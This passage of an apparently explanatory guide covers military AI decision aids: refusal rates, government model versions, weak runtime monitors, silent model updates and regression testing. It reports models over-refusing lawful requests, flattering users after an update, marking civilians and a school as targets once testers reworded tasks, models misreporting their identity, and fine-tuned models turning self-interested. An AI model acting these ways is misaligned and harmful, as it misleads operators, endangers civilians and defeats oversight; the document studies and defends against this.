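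*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives one reason for caution about models with few refusals. It compared safety-trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini with "helpful-only" versions, which refuse much less. When reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, the helpful-only versions became substantially more misaligned. Fine-tuning on examples of wrong answers did not produce the same gap. The result matters most to an integrator who plans further reinforcement learning, because a faulty reward could do more damage to a model that has lost its refusals.

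No public experiment appears to have tested a military model for emergent misalignment after its refusals were removed. FitzGerald and colleagues tested knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, which would not reveal a new tendency to give harmful advice. The drop on TruthfulQA could be a simple loss of accuracy. An integrator who removes refusals should run the crisis scenarios described earlier, along with open-ended questions unrelated to the military, on the model before and after the change. The integrator should also check the fine-tuning data for systematic errors, such as dangerous medical advice, since these are closer to what caused emergent misalignment in the experiments.

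### Whether a military aid should refuse anything

Refusals are hardest to justify when a soldier has little time and nobody else to ask. A patrol that finds an improvised bomb needs to know how such devices work, and people could die if the model responds with a lecture on safety instead. Johns and colleagues found few refusals overall but point out that they tend to occur on high-stakes questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

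A refusal can interrupt an unlawful order, or a lawful one based on a mistake, such as a strike request that gives a hospital's coordinates. FitzGerald and colleagues write that a model must not refuse a legitimate query, but the text of a query often does not show whether it is legitimate. When The Intercept reported on the Pentagon's request in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. She also objected to companies making decisions about warfare that are a state's responsibility, so she was not defending vendors' current refusals.

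Inherited refusals are a poor legal safeguard because they do not match what the law prohibits. The veterans' test suggests that models decline many lawful requests. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found the opposite failure in newer models asked to mark targets in drone and satellite images. Refusals were uncommon, testers easily got around them, and in the drone images the models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately.

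One of the tests used satellite images of Minab taken before the strike on its elementary school. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models did not mark it at first, but did so in 28% to 41% of trials when the testers presented the task differently. Vals AI did not test real military systems, measure compliance with the law of war, or ask the models to decide on strikes. Even so, a command that relied on refusals would have given such a school little protection.

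Frequent refusals of lawful requests also make it easier for officers to ignore refusals of unlawful ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is unlawful, and the aid refuses 95% of unlawful requests but also 30% of lawful ones. Only about 0.3% of its refusals would then concern an unlawful request, and officers would soon learn to reword their questions until the aid answered. If it refused only 1% of lawful requests, the share would rise to about 9%, which might be enough to make an officer stop and check.

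An acceptance test should measure how often the aid declines lawful requests and how often it fulfils unlawful ones. The staff could work with a military lawyer to write pairs of requests, one lawful and one unlawful, that differ only in one legally important fact, such as whether a building is a radar station or a working hospital. Officers should also read the apparent answers to lawful requests and mark any that lack the specific facts requested, since a program that finds refusals by searching for apologetic wording could miss these.

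If the aid refuses too many lawful requests, the integrator can first check whether a runtime filter is responsible, because changing a filter does not affect the weights. It can then compare other base models before it considers editing this one. Some refusals will probably remain, so the interface should label them and still show any relevant documents the aid retrieved. A patrol could then read a bomb-disposal manual even if the model declined to summarise it.

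## Government versions of commercial models

Several vendors offer state customers a government version, a variant of a commercial model that the vendor has trained or configured for them. An integrator who wants fewer refusals may therefore not have to edit a model. Buyers cannot tell from the label alone whether a government version behaves differently from the civilian model, because one vendor may have retrained the model while another may have only moved it to more secure servers.

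### What a vendor can change

A vendor can change the model's training, its runtime filters, the usage policy or the hosting. The officer with the planning aid might ask again how the adversary would attack the supply ships.

Extra training changes the weights, so it can make a model answer requests it previously refused. It can also change behaviour that the vendor did not mean to change, as it did with the small Mistral model described earlier. Removing a runtime filter is a more limited change because it does not alter the weights.

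In the usage policy, the customer agrees not to use the model for certain purposes. Changing the policy does not change the model's output. An officer who has the vendor's written permission to ask about attacks on ships may still get a refusal, or may get a full answer to a question that the policy forbids. Hosting, which covers the servers, the network and the people who run them, determines who can read the officer's question, who can replace the model and whether the model can search the web, but moving a model to a government cloud does not make it refuse less.

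### Claude Gov

The best-documented government version is Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for US national security customers. Much of the public information comes from the lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

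The court treats these facts as undisputed because the government's lawyers did not contest them. The lawyers had strong reason to challenge a false statement, so the account is more credible than a press release. But most of it rests on declarations by Anthropic's executives about their own company's product.

The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has a much weaker version of the real-time safeguards. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block an answer or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If a planning aid built on Claude Gov returned a blank response, the cause would probably be a network fault or a filter that someone else had added. The order does not identify who reads the scores, and a buyer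 should find out, because the log is useful only if somebody reviews it.

By January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court calls the policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab.

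Much less is public about the training. In its announcement of Claude Gov, Anthropic says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand defence and intelligence documents better, are more proficient in important languages and dialects, and interpret cybersecurity data better. It gives no figures for these improvements. In its court complaint, quoted in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026), the company adds that Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis.

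Anthropic trains its general models towards *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a written statement of how they should act and why. It applies to "mainline, general-access" models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Özden notes that it is unclear what the equivalent text for Claude Gov contained. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a few civilian refusals or trained the model towards different priorities. Removing refusals would mainly affect whether a planning aid answers, while changing priorities could also affect which course of action it ranks first.

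Allies may not be able to buy this version, since Anthropic built it "exclusively for U.S. national security customers". In a combined headquarters, an American officer could therefore get an answer from Claude while an allied officer, using a different version, is refused an answer to the same question.

### The CDC's refused prompts

A government customer can also end up with the wrong version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, was using a commercial Claude model instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. In later emails with the Pentagon, the company called the issue "almost resolved".

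The government's lawyers cited the incident repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the company had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The court's order does not describe the refused prompts. One guess is that they were routine questions about dangerous pathogens that resembled requests for help with a biological weapon.

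A purchase record that listed the product only as "Claude" would have been accurate but would not have revealed the mistake. The opposite mistake is also possible. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. A monitor that cannot block anything may suit a few cleared analysts who work on a closed network and answer to a commander, but it is harder to justify for thousands of office workers whose requests the civilian version would never refuse.

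### ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil

Accounts disagree on whether the ChatGPT model on the Pentagon's office portal differs from the commercial one. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a "custom version" with safeguards in both the model and the platform. Two days later, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was offering the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard guardrails, so it could still refuse some prompts. By August the product was called ChatGPT Mil, and a defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) described it as "separate from the commercial model".

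The official was explaining why sensitive data needs a separate environment, so the remark is better evidence about how the model is hosted than about how it was trained. All three accounts could be true if OpenAI placed its ordinary model inside a customised, isolated service. OpenAI may also have changed the model between February and August. The Pentagon's announcement of ChatGPT Mil describes features such as file storage and projects, but gives no information about refusals.

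Official approval does not establish that a model is suitable as a decision aid. A former defence official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment for a government version of a commercial model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. These checks on hosting are important, but a model could pass them and still refuse half of an officer's questions or lean towards force in a crisis.

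Google and xAI removed some "model-level restrictions" for the Pentagon, according to Albergotti, but it is not public which ones, or whether the companies retrained the models or only changed their settings. The Pentagon's announcement of Grok for Government lists three reasoning modes: Auto, Fast and Expert. If the government version refuses more often when it reasons, as the public Grok 4.1 Fast did in the veterans' test, an officer could get a refusal instead of an answer just by choosing a different mode.

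Gemini for Government can check its answers against Google Search. The Pentagon says this checking "dramatically reduces" invented facts, but searching the web also exposes the model to hijacking. A test of Gemini without search would not measure either effect.

### Filters on classified networks

OpenAI and Google have made different arrangements for runtime filters on classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company runs the filters itself, can update them, and has "full discretion" over them. OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud, has cleared staff involved, and does not provide "guardrails off" models. Google's agreement, as quoted by 9to5Google, requires the company to help adjust its "safety settings and filters at the government's request" and gives it no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

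| Version | Training | Runtime filters | Usage terms | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Refuses less with classified material, details unpublished | Monitor records risk scores, cannot block | Looser than the commercial policy, with two firm prohibitions | Partners' platforms |
| ChatGPT Mil | Possibly the same as the civilian model | Present, details unpublished | All lawful uses | Government cloud, unclassified |
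| OpenAI models on classified networks | Includes safety training, details unpublished | OpenAI runs and updates them | All lawful uses, with stated limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions | Cloud only |
| Gemini | Some model-level restrictions reportedly removed, method unknown | On classified networks, Google adjusts them on request | All lawful uses | Unclassified and classified networks |
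| Grok | Some model-level restrictions reportedly removed, method unknown | Unpublished | All lawful uses | Unclassified and classified networks |

Each arrangement has a drawback for the customer. A filter that OpenAI controls could block a legitimate request during an operation, and the company could change the filter after the acceptance test. Google's arrangement gives the Pentagon more control, but officials must then decide what the filters should block and retest the system after each adjustment. With Claude Gov, the vendor's only technical barrier is the model's own training.

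OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's, and that other laboratories have reduced their guardrails and rely mainly on usage policies. The court's description of Claude Gov's monitor partly supports this. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. The two companies compete for the same customers, so neither is a neutral judge of the other.

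Critics doubt that the terms are as firm as the companies suggest. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google's deal relies on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe OpenAI's announcement that its contract excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

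Little can be established from the contracts because the government has redacted so much of them. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages through a lawsuit. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside combatant commands and contains a section titled "System Oversight" that the government redacted completely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

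### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

An expanded version of the 2025 prototype contract, numbered P00003, was disclosed through the same lawsuit. In it, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", among other things, and defined these as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also obtained a separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

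OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But the news site had requested only final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to the reporters that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one without giving a date.

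A Pentagon spokesperson then stated that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This is compatible with OpenAI's account, and so is the paper of February 6, if the two sides signed a later text with the same number. But a contract can call for fewer refusals without using those words. The amendment of February 27 has the same heading about refining Mission Models, and the government has redacted everything beneath it. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to check its interpretation, though the documents came from the government.)

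The documents are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model. It is still unclear whether OpenAI agreed to supply one, and nothing released so far shows that it built one. OpenAI says it does not provide models without safety training, but a model could have that training and still refuse less than the public ChatGPT. The company has also advertised custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

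"Minimal refusal rates" would be hard to test as a specification because the released text does not set a number or describe the requests it covers. A model that answered every request would satisfy it, even if one was to plan an attack on a working hospital. The paired lawful and unlawful requests described earlier would make a better specification.

### Public evaluations and the government version

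The wargames, the veterans' questions and the tests with drone images all used versions of closed models that the public could buy, so the results may not apply to government versions. A model trained to refuse less would probably answer more of the veterans' questions, but nobody can infer from this whether it would recommend force more often.

Anthropic states that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. If Claude Gov refuses less with classified material, as the company claims, at least some of its test results should differ from those of the commercial model. Outside researchers cannot measure the difference because only people who work in classified environments have access to Claude Gov.

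Some evidence exists but is not public. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud providers test every new Claude model before operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing, which makes it more independent than a vendor's own evaluation. The order does not report any scores, so it does not show how well the models perform.

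The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, questions whether the Pentagon has enough data to examine proprietary systems properly. It also notes that the department has sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm. The center's doubt about data is consistent with the court's account, because officials can test a model's answers without the vendor's data but need information about its training to know which changes to look for.

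A buyer can partly check whether a commercial model's published results apply to the government version by running public, unclassified test questions on the closed network. Suppose the commercial model has a published score of 80% on 500 questions. If the government version scores 78%, the difference could easily be due to chance, since two such scores can differ by about five points even when the models are equally good. A score of 68% would be strong evidence that the published result does not apply. A matching score is reassuring only about the skill that the questions test, so the staff should repeat the comparison for refusals, crisis advice and anything else that matters to the command.

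### Questions for the vendor

Customers tend to negotiate over the usage policy because it is written down. *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* (2026) argues that military buyers should also ask about the principles that vendors instil during post-training. The following questions cover all four layers.

1. Which commercial release is the parent of this version, and what is the exact identifier of each?
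2. Did the vendor change the weights? If so, at what stage of training, with what kinds of data, and to change which behaviour?
3. What written principles did the vendor train this version towards, and may the buyer read them?
4. Which tests did the vendor run on this version itself, and how do the results compare with the parent's?
5. Which refusals did the vendor keep on purpose, and which lawful requests does the model still decline?
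6. Which filters examine prompts and answers? Who runs them, who can read their logs, and what does the officer see when one blocks an answer?
7. Which lawful uses does the usage policy forbid, and does any technical measure enforce those limits?
8. Where does the model run, who can read the prompts, and can it reach the web?
9. Who may change the training, filters or settings after the acceptance test, including any engineers the vendor places with the command?

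A vendor may have good reasons to keep its training data secret, but it can answer the fourth question without revealing any of that data. If the vendor has no results for the government version, the buyer should treat that version as untested, however well the commercial model has performed.

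## Detecting and controlling changes of model version

An acceptance test shows how a system performed on the day of the test. The company that hosts the model can change it the next day without changing its name, and an officer using the planning aid will see the same screen as before. A silent update is a change of this kind made without telling users.

How much can change depends on who runs the model. An integrator that runs an open-weight model controls every change to it. A delivered model changes when someone installs a new version, and who can do so became an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A hosted model has the most parts that can change without the user seeing it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that a model's name refers to a service whose parts the vendor combines for each request and updates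 on separate schedules.

| What can change | What the vendor does | What an officer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains the model further or replaces it | A different option ranked first |
| Hidden instructions | Edits the text placed ahead of every request | More caution, or a new tone |
| Runtime filters | Blocks more or fewer answers | Blanks where there used to be answers |
| Routing | Sends some requests to another model or server | Good and poor drafts by turns |
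| Numerical precision | Rounds the weights to run the model more cheaply | A few more mistakes, with no clear pattern |
| Serving software and hardware | Installs new code or chips | Usually nothing, occasionally garbled text |

Hidden instructions are the easiest to change because they are only text. Three times in 2025, altered instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

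The output of an unchanged model also varies, partly because of its temperature setting and partly because of how requests are batched. The servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the arithmetic is rounded. Rounding can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks. One odd draft is therefore poor evidence that the model has been updated.

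### Pinned versions and withdrawal dates

A floating name such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever release the vendor currently chooses. A pinned version such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should point to the same release until the vendor withdraws it.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's behaviour can change under a floating name. The researchers had a simulated user hold long conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories with OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest". When they repeated the test two months later under the same name, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. OpenAI had broken no promise, since it offers that name so that researchers can test the model behind the ChatGPT app, but an integrator who built a decision aid on it would have been at fault.

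Pinning a model version fixes the weights but not necessarily the rest of the configuration that produces the answers. OpenAI's older interface returns a code with each answer that identifies this configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, using the same prompt every time. The four dated releases they tested each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any release's answers.

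This shows that the configuration behind a pinned name keeps changing, but a new code does not necessarily mean that the answers have changed. Chauvin and colleagues had monitored gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the release with 129 codes, from June to December 2025 with a much more direct test, described below, and detected no change in its output. The periods differ, but the most likely explanation is that most of the codes reflect changes in servers and software that hardly affect the answers. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated, and its newer interface does not supply one.

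A pinned version also has an end date. The table compares Microsoft's terms for Azure Government, its cloud for US public agencies, with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* as of December 2026.

| | Azure Government | Anthropic's own platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Normal life | 18 months from the commercial launch | At least a year for current models |
| Notice of withdrawal | At least 60 days, with a reminder at 30 | At least 60 days |
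| Overlap with the replacement | About 30 days in the government cloud | Varies, four months for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| On the final day | Automatic upgrade or an error, depending on the type of service | An error |

The 18 months run from the commercial launch, so a model that reaches the government cloud six months later has only a year left there. After month 12, Microsoft also stops offering the model to new customers, and it treats each subscription as a separate customer. A second headquarters that wanted to copy a successful planning aid might therefore be unable to obtain the model the first headquarters had tested.

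Customers can try the replacement in Microsoft's commercial cloud about 90 days before Microsoft retires the old version, but only with test cases they are allowed to send there. Microsoft also reserves the right to withdraw a model on shorter notice if the model has a security problem.

Notice periods have become shorter. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, an earlier version of the company's terms, promised six months. The company gave about six months' notice for the retirements it announced in January and June 2025, but only about two months for those it has announced since April 2026. Its cloud partners set their own dates. The 60-day promise covers publicly released models, so it does not determine how long an agency can keep Claude Gov.

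Thirty or sixty days is little time to replace a model in a military system. According to Vincent, Emil Michael said in September 2026 that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that the work on Maven had finished months earlier. That migration involved many systems and a change of vendor, so changing a model version at a single headquarters should take less effort. But the headquarters still has to repeat its acceptance test, including the crisis scenarios that officers must read.

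### Why a fine-tune or a tested prompt does not carry over

Fine-tuning changes a base model's weights from θ to θ + Δ, where Δ is a long list of small adjustments, each of which applies only to the weight it was computed for. The next base model has different weights φ, often in a different number and arrangement, and the weight at a given position has a different function. Adding Δ to φ would therefore be impossible in many cases and harmful in most others. The integrator has to fine-tune the new model on the same records, and the result may differ from the old model in its knowledge, its refusals and how readily it recommends force.

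A tested prompt is easier to copy to a new model, but the old test results don't apply to that model. The integrator worded the standing instructions based on how one model responded to them. Another model may follow "always give three options" literally and offer a third option that no officer would consider, or write dates in a format that the sailing-time program cannot read.

Sometimes the new model does not accept the old settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, so a request that includes it returns an error. An integrator who had set the temperature near zero to make the aid's advice repeatable would need another method. The training records, test cases, document collection and calculating tools can still be used with the new model, and they are more valuable to the command than the fine-tuned weights.

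### Changes that reached users

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes in code.

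The study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou is weaker evidence of silent updates than its reputation suggests because, as Chauvin and colleagues note, OpenAI offered the two versions as different releases. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, objects that neither this study nor later ones like it state how small a change they could detect. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did report that the two versions disagreed with themselves 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again, so a fall of 33 points is not noise. However, GPT-4 may have changed its habitual answer without losing any skill in arithmetic, since a model that always gave the same answer would score 50% on an even mixture of primes and composites.

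In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout finished on April 25 and that the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

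OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It did not announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It edited the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night, April 27, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In under a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new one, and the new one with different instructions.

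A planning aid with this fault would praise whichever course of action the officer seemed to prefer. A test of factual accuracy could miss it. The update concerned the ChatGPT app, so pinning a dated release should have protected an integrator from the change.

Pinning would not have helped with the faults that Anthropic disclosed in September 2025. InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's account of three overlapping faults in the systems that run its models. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A wrong setting corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days. A fault in the compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations for the chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

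The weights and names stayed the same throughout. The problems were hard to diagnose because each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Routing was also "sticky", meaning a user whose request had gone to the wrong server would probably be sent there again. One headquarters could therefore have received many poor drafts while a tester elsewhere saw none. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records the incident as resolved on September 17.

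More recent evidence concerns judgements like those a decision aid makes. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms, twice a day for 30 days in September and October. The scores were mostly stable, but three of the services changed during the month.

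- Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data on six days. On those days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less effective.
- Mistral's chatbot lowered its stated confidence by about a point on a five-point scale on September 27 and kept it there. The only visible signs were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing one.
- Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal. Nothing in the interface or in the model's description of itself revealed this.

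Vasilyev used consumer apps, which vendors change more freely than the interfaces they sell to developers, and does not know what caused the Opus episode. Vasilyev also identified the five neutral days only after inspecting the data. But 11 of 12 measures still differed by more than chance would explain when the comparison was between the periods before and after the release date of Opus 5.5. If a staff had tested its aid in one of those weeks and used it in another, the aid would have behaved somewhat differently in use than in testing.

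### Checking from outside whether the model is the same

Asking a model for its name does not reliably identify it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations, and that a short instruction made every substitute model identify itself as the model it had replaced.

A better approach is to compare answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether chance alone could explain the difference in their answers. According to *AgentProv* (2026), this test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models.

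Sensitive tests of this kind can also wrongly indicate that a vendor has changed the model. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, the test rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of attempts when the answers came late in a long conversation and the reference answers came from new conversations. Testers therefore have to compare answers given under the same conditions.

Tests for changes over time are now cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts these probabilities slightly. They tracked 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found two changes across four Azure services, one across 14 xAI services and none across 19 OpenAI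 services.

Hourly monitoring cost about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the older statistical test. However, no provider confirmed a change, and only 23% of the services on a large marketplace supplied the probabilities the method needs. The team also set a high threshold for an alarm, so its finding of no changes for OpenAI does not rule out small ones.

In a second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for probabilities by searching for prompts on which two candidates for the first token of the answer are almost exactly tied. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by d and the temperature is T, the higher-scoring token appears with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)). When d is zero, each token appears half the time. If an update shifts d to 0.1, the favoured token appears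 52.5% of the time at a temperature of 1, and a tester would need thousands of answers to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.01, it appears more than 99.99% of the time, and a handful of answers would be enough.

The team monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public change log confirmed that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, and Anthropic's removal of the temperature setting would prevent anyone from running the method at a low temperature on its service.

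*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detects changes by comparing the meanings of 800 very short answers. In trials on the researchers' own server, it detected a new model version, lower numerical precision and different serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in sampling temperature. It also flagged a change at a commercial provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Because such monitors are sensitive enough to detect a hardware change, an alarm gives little indication of whether the advice got worse.

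Besides changes from routine maintenance, buyers who use resellers risk getting a different model from the one they paid for. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by testing it on facts at the edge of its knowledge, where models differ most. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a controlled trial, then found that 7 of 28 grey-market reseller services did not match the models they claimed to sell. Agencies that buy from authorised platforms run less risk of this, but a subcontractor looking for a cheap coding assistant might not buy from one.

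A dishonest seller can cheat most of these tests by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, a simple filter recognised 98% of test questions of several common kinds while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. KBF's factual questions were much harder to spot.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger remedy, cryptographic attestation. The vendor runs the model inside a protected part of the processor, which signs each answer together with a record of the exact configuration, so any change alters the record. This needs special hardware and the vendor's cooperation, and nobody yet offers it for large models at commercial scale. Unlike a researcher, a large government customer might be able to demand that cooperation.

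### The regression test

A regression test repeats the same cases on a changed system to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. When the outside checks indicate that the model may have changed, the regression test shows whether the change matters to the command.

1. Pin the version, and choose a type of service that does not upgrade automatically. On Azure Government this means reserved capacity, which stops working on the withdrawal date if nobody has moved to the replacement.
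2. Log the version with every output, along with the time, any configuration code, and the versions of the standing instructions, documents and filters. If a fault comes to light later, the staff can then find every plan drafted while it lasted.
3. Run the unchanged system against itself several times before comparing anything. The differences show how much of any later change could be noise.
4. Run a short fixed set every day through the same accounts and network that officers use, and the full set before each new release and after each alarm.
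5. Write down the threshold for rejecting a version before seeing its results. Set a separate one for each kind of case, and list outputs that fail the version on their own, such as an unlawful course of action.
6. Run the old and new versions in parallel on real requests. Officers see only the old version's drafts until the new one passes.
7. Keep a way back. While both versions are available, this means a switch to the old one. After withdrawal, it means a second approved model or a practised manual procedure.

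Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models. However, a headquarters cannot switch back to a model that is only in the vendor's archive. An integrator using an open-weight model can keep its own copy of the old version indefinitely.

The size of the full set depends on the smallest decline that the command wants to catch. Suppose the planning aid now handles 90% of cases correctly, and the staff want to detect a fall to 85%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of independent cases needed for each version is

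n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle term measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference to be detected, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

With only 100 cases per version, the chance of detecting the same fall is about 19%. A set that small would reliably reveal only a larger fall, to about 75%. Running the same 100 cases every day for a week does not provide as much information as running 700 different cases, so the staff could divide the full set into seven parts and run one each day, covering every case each week.

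Testing both versions on the same cases takes fewer cases, because only those on which the versions disagree help measure the difference. If 8% of cases go from right to wrong with the new version and 3% go from wrong to right, accuracy again falls by five points, but about 340 cases are enough to detect the fall. Kaplan recommends this paired design and also counts rewordings of a question as one case, for the same reason as in the acceptance test.

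A model can pass the test and still have changed. If the old version scores 90% on 680 cases and the new one scores 89% on another 680, the true fall could be as large as 4.3 points. Reporting this upper limit is more useful to a commander than reporting "no significant difference". Daily testing at the 5% level, however, would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model, so daily tests need a stricter level, such as 0.1%, which would produce one roughly every three years.

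A single overall score can hide a serious change. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful medical advice and then measured their behaviour in several areas. The models became more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but an average score across all the areas would not have shown these changes.

One of the two models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan produced these changes deliberately in small models, so vendors' updates may have different effects. Still, if officers can switch an aid between a fast and a careful mode, the staff should run the regression test in both.

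### The cost of keeping an old version

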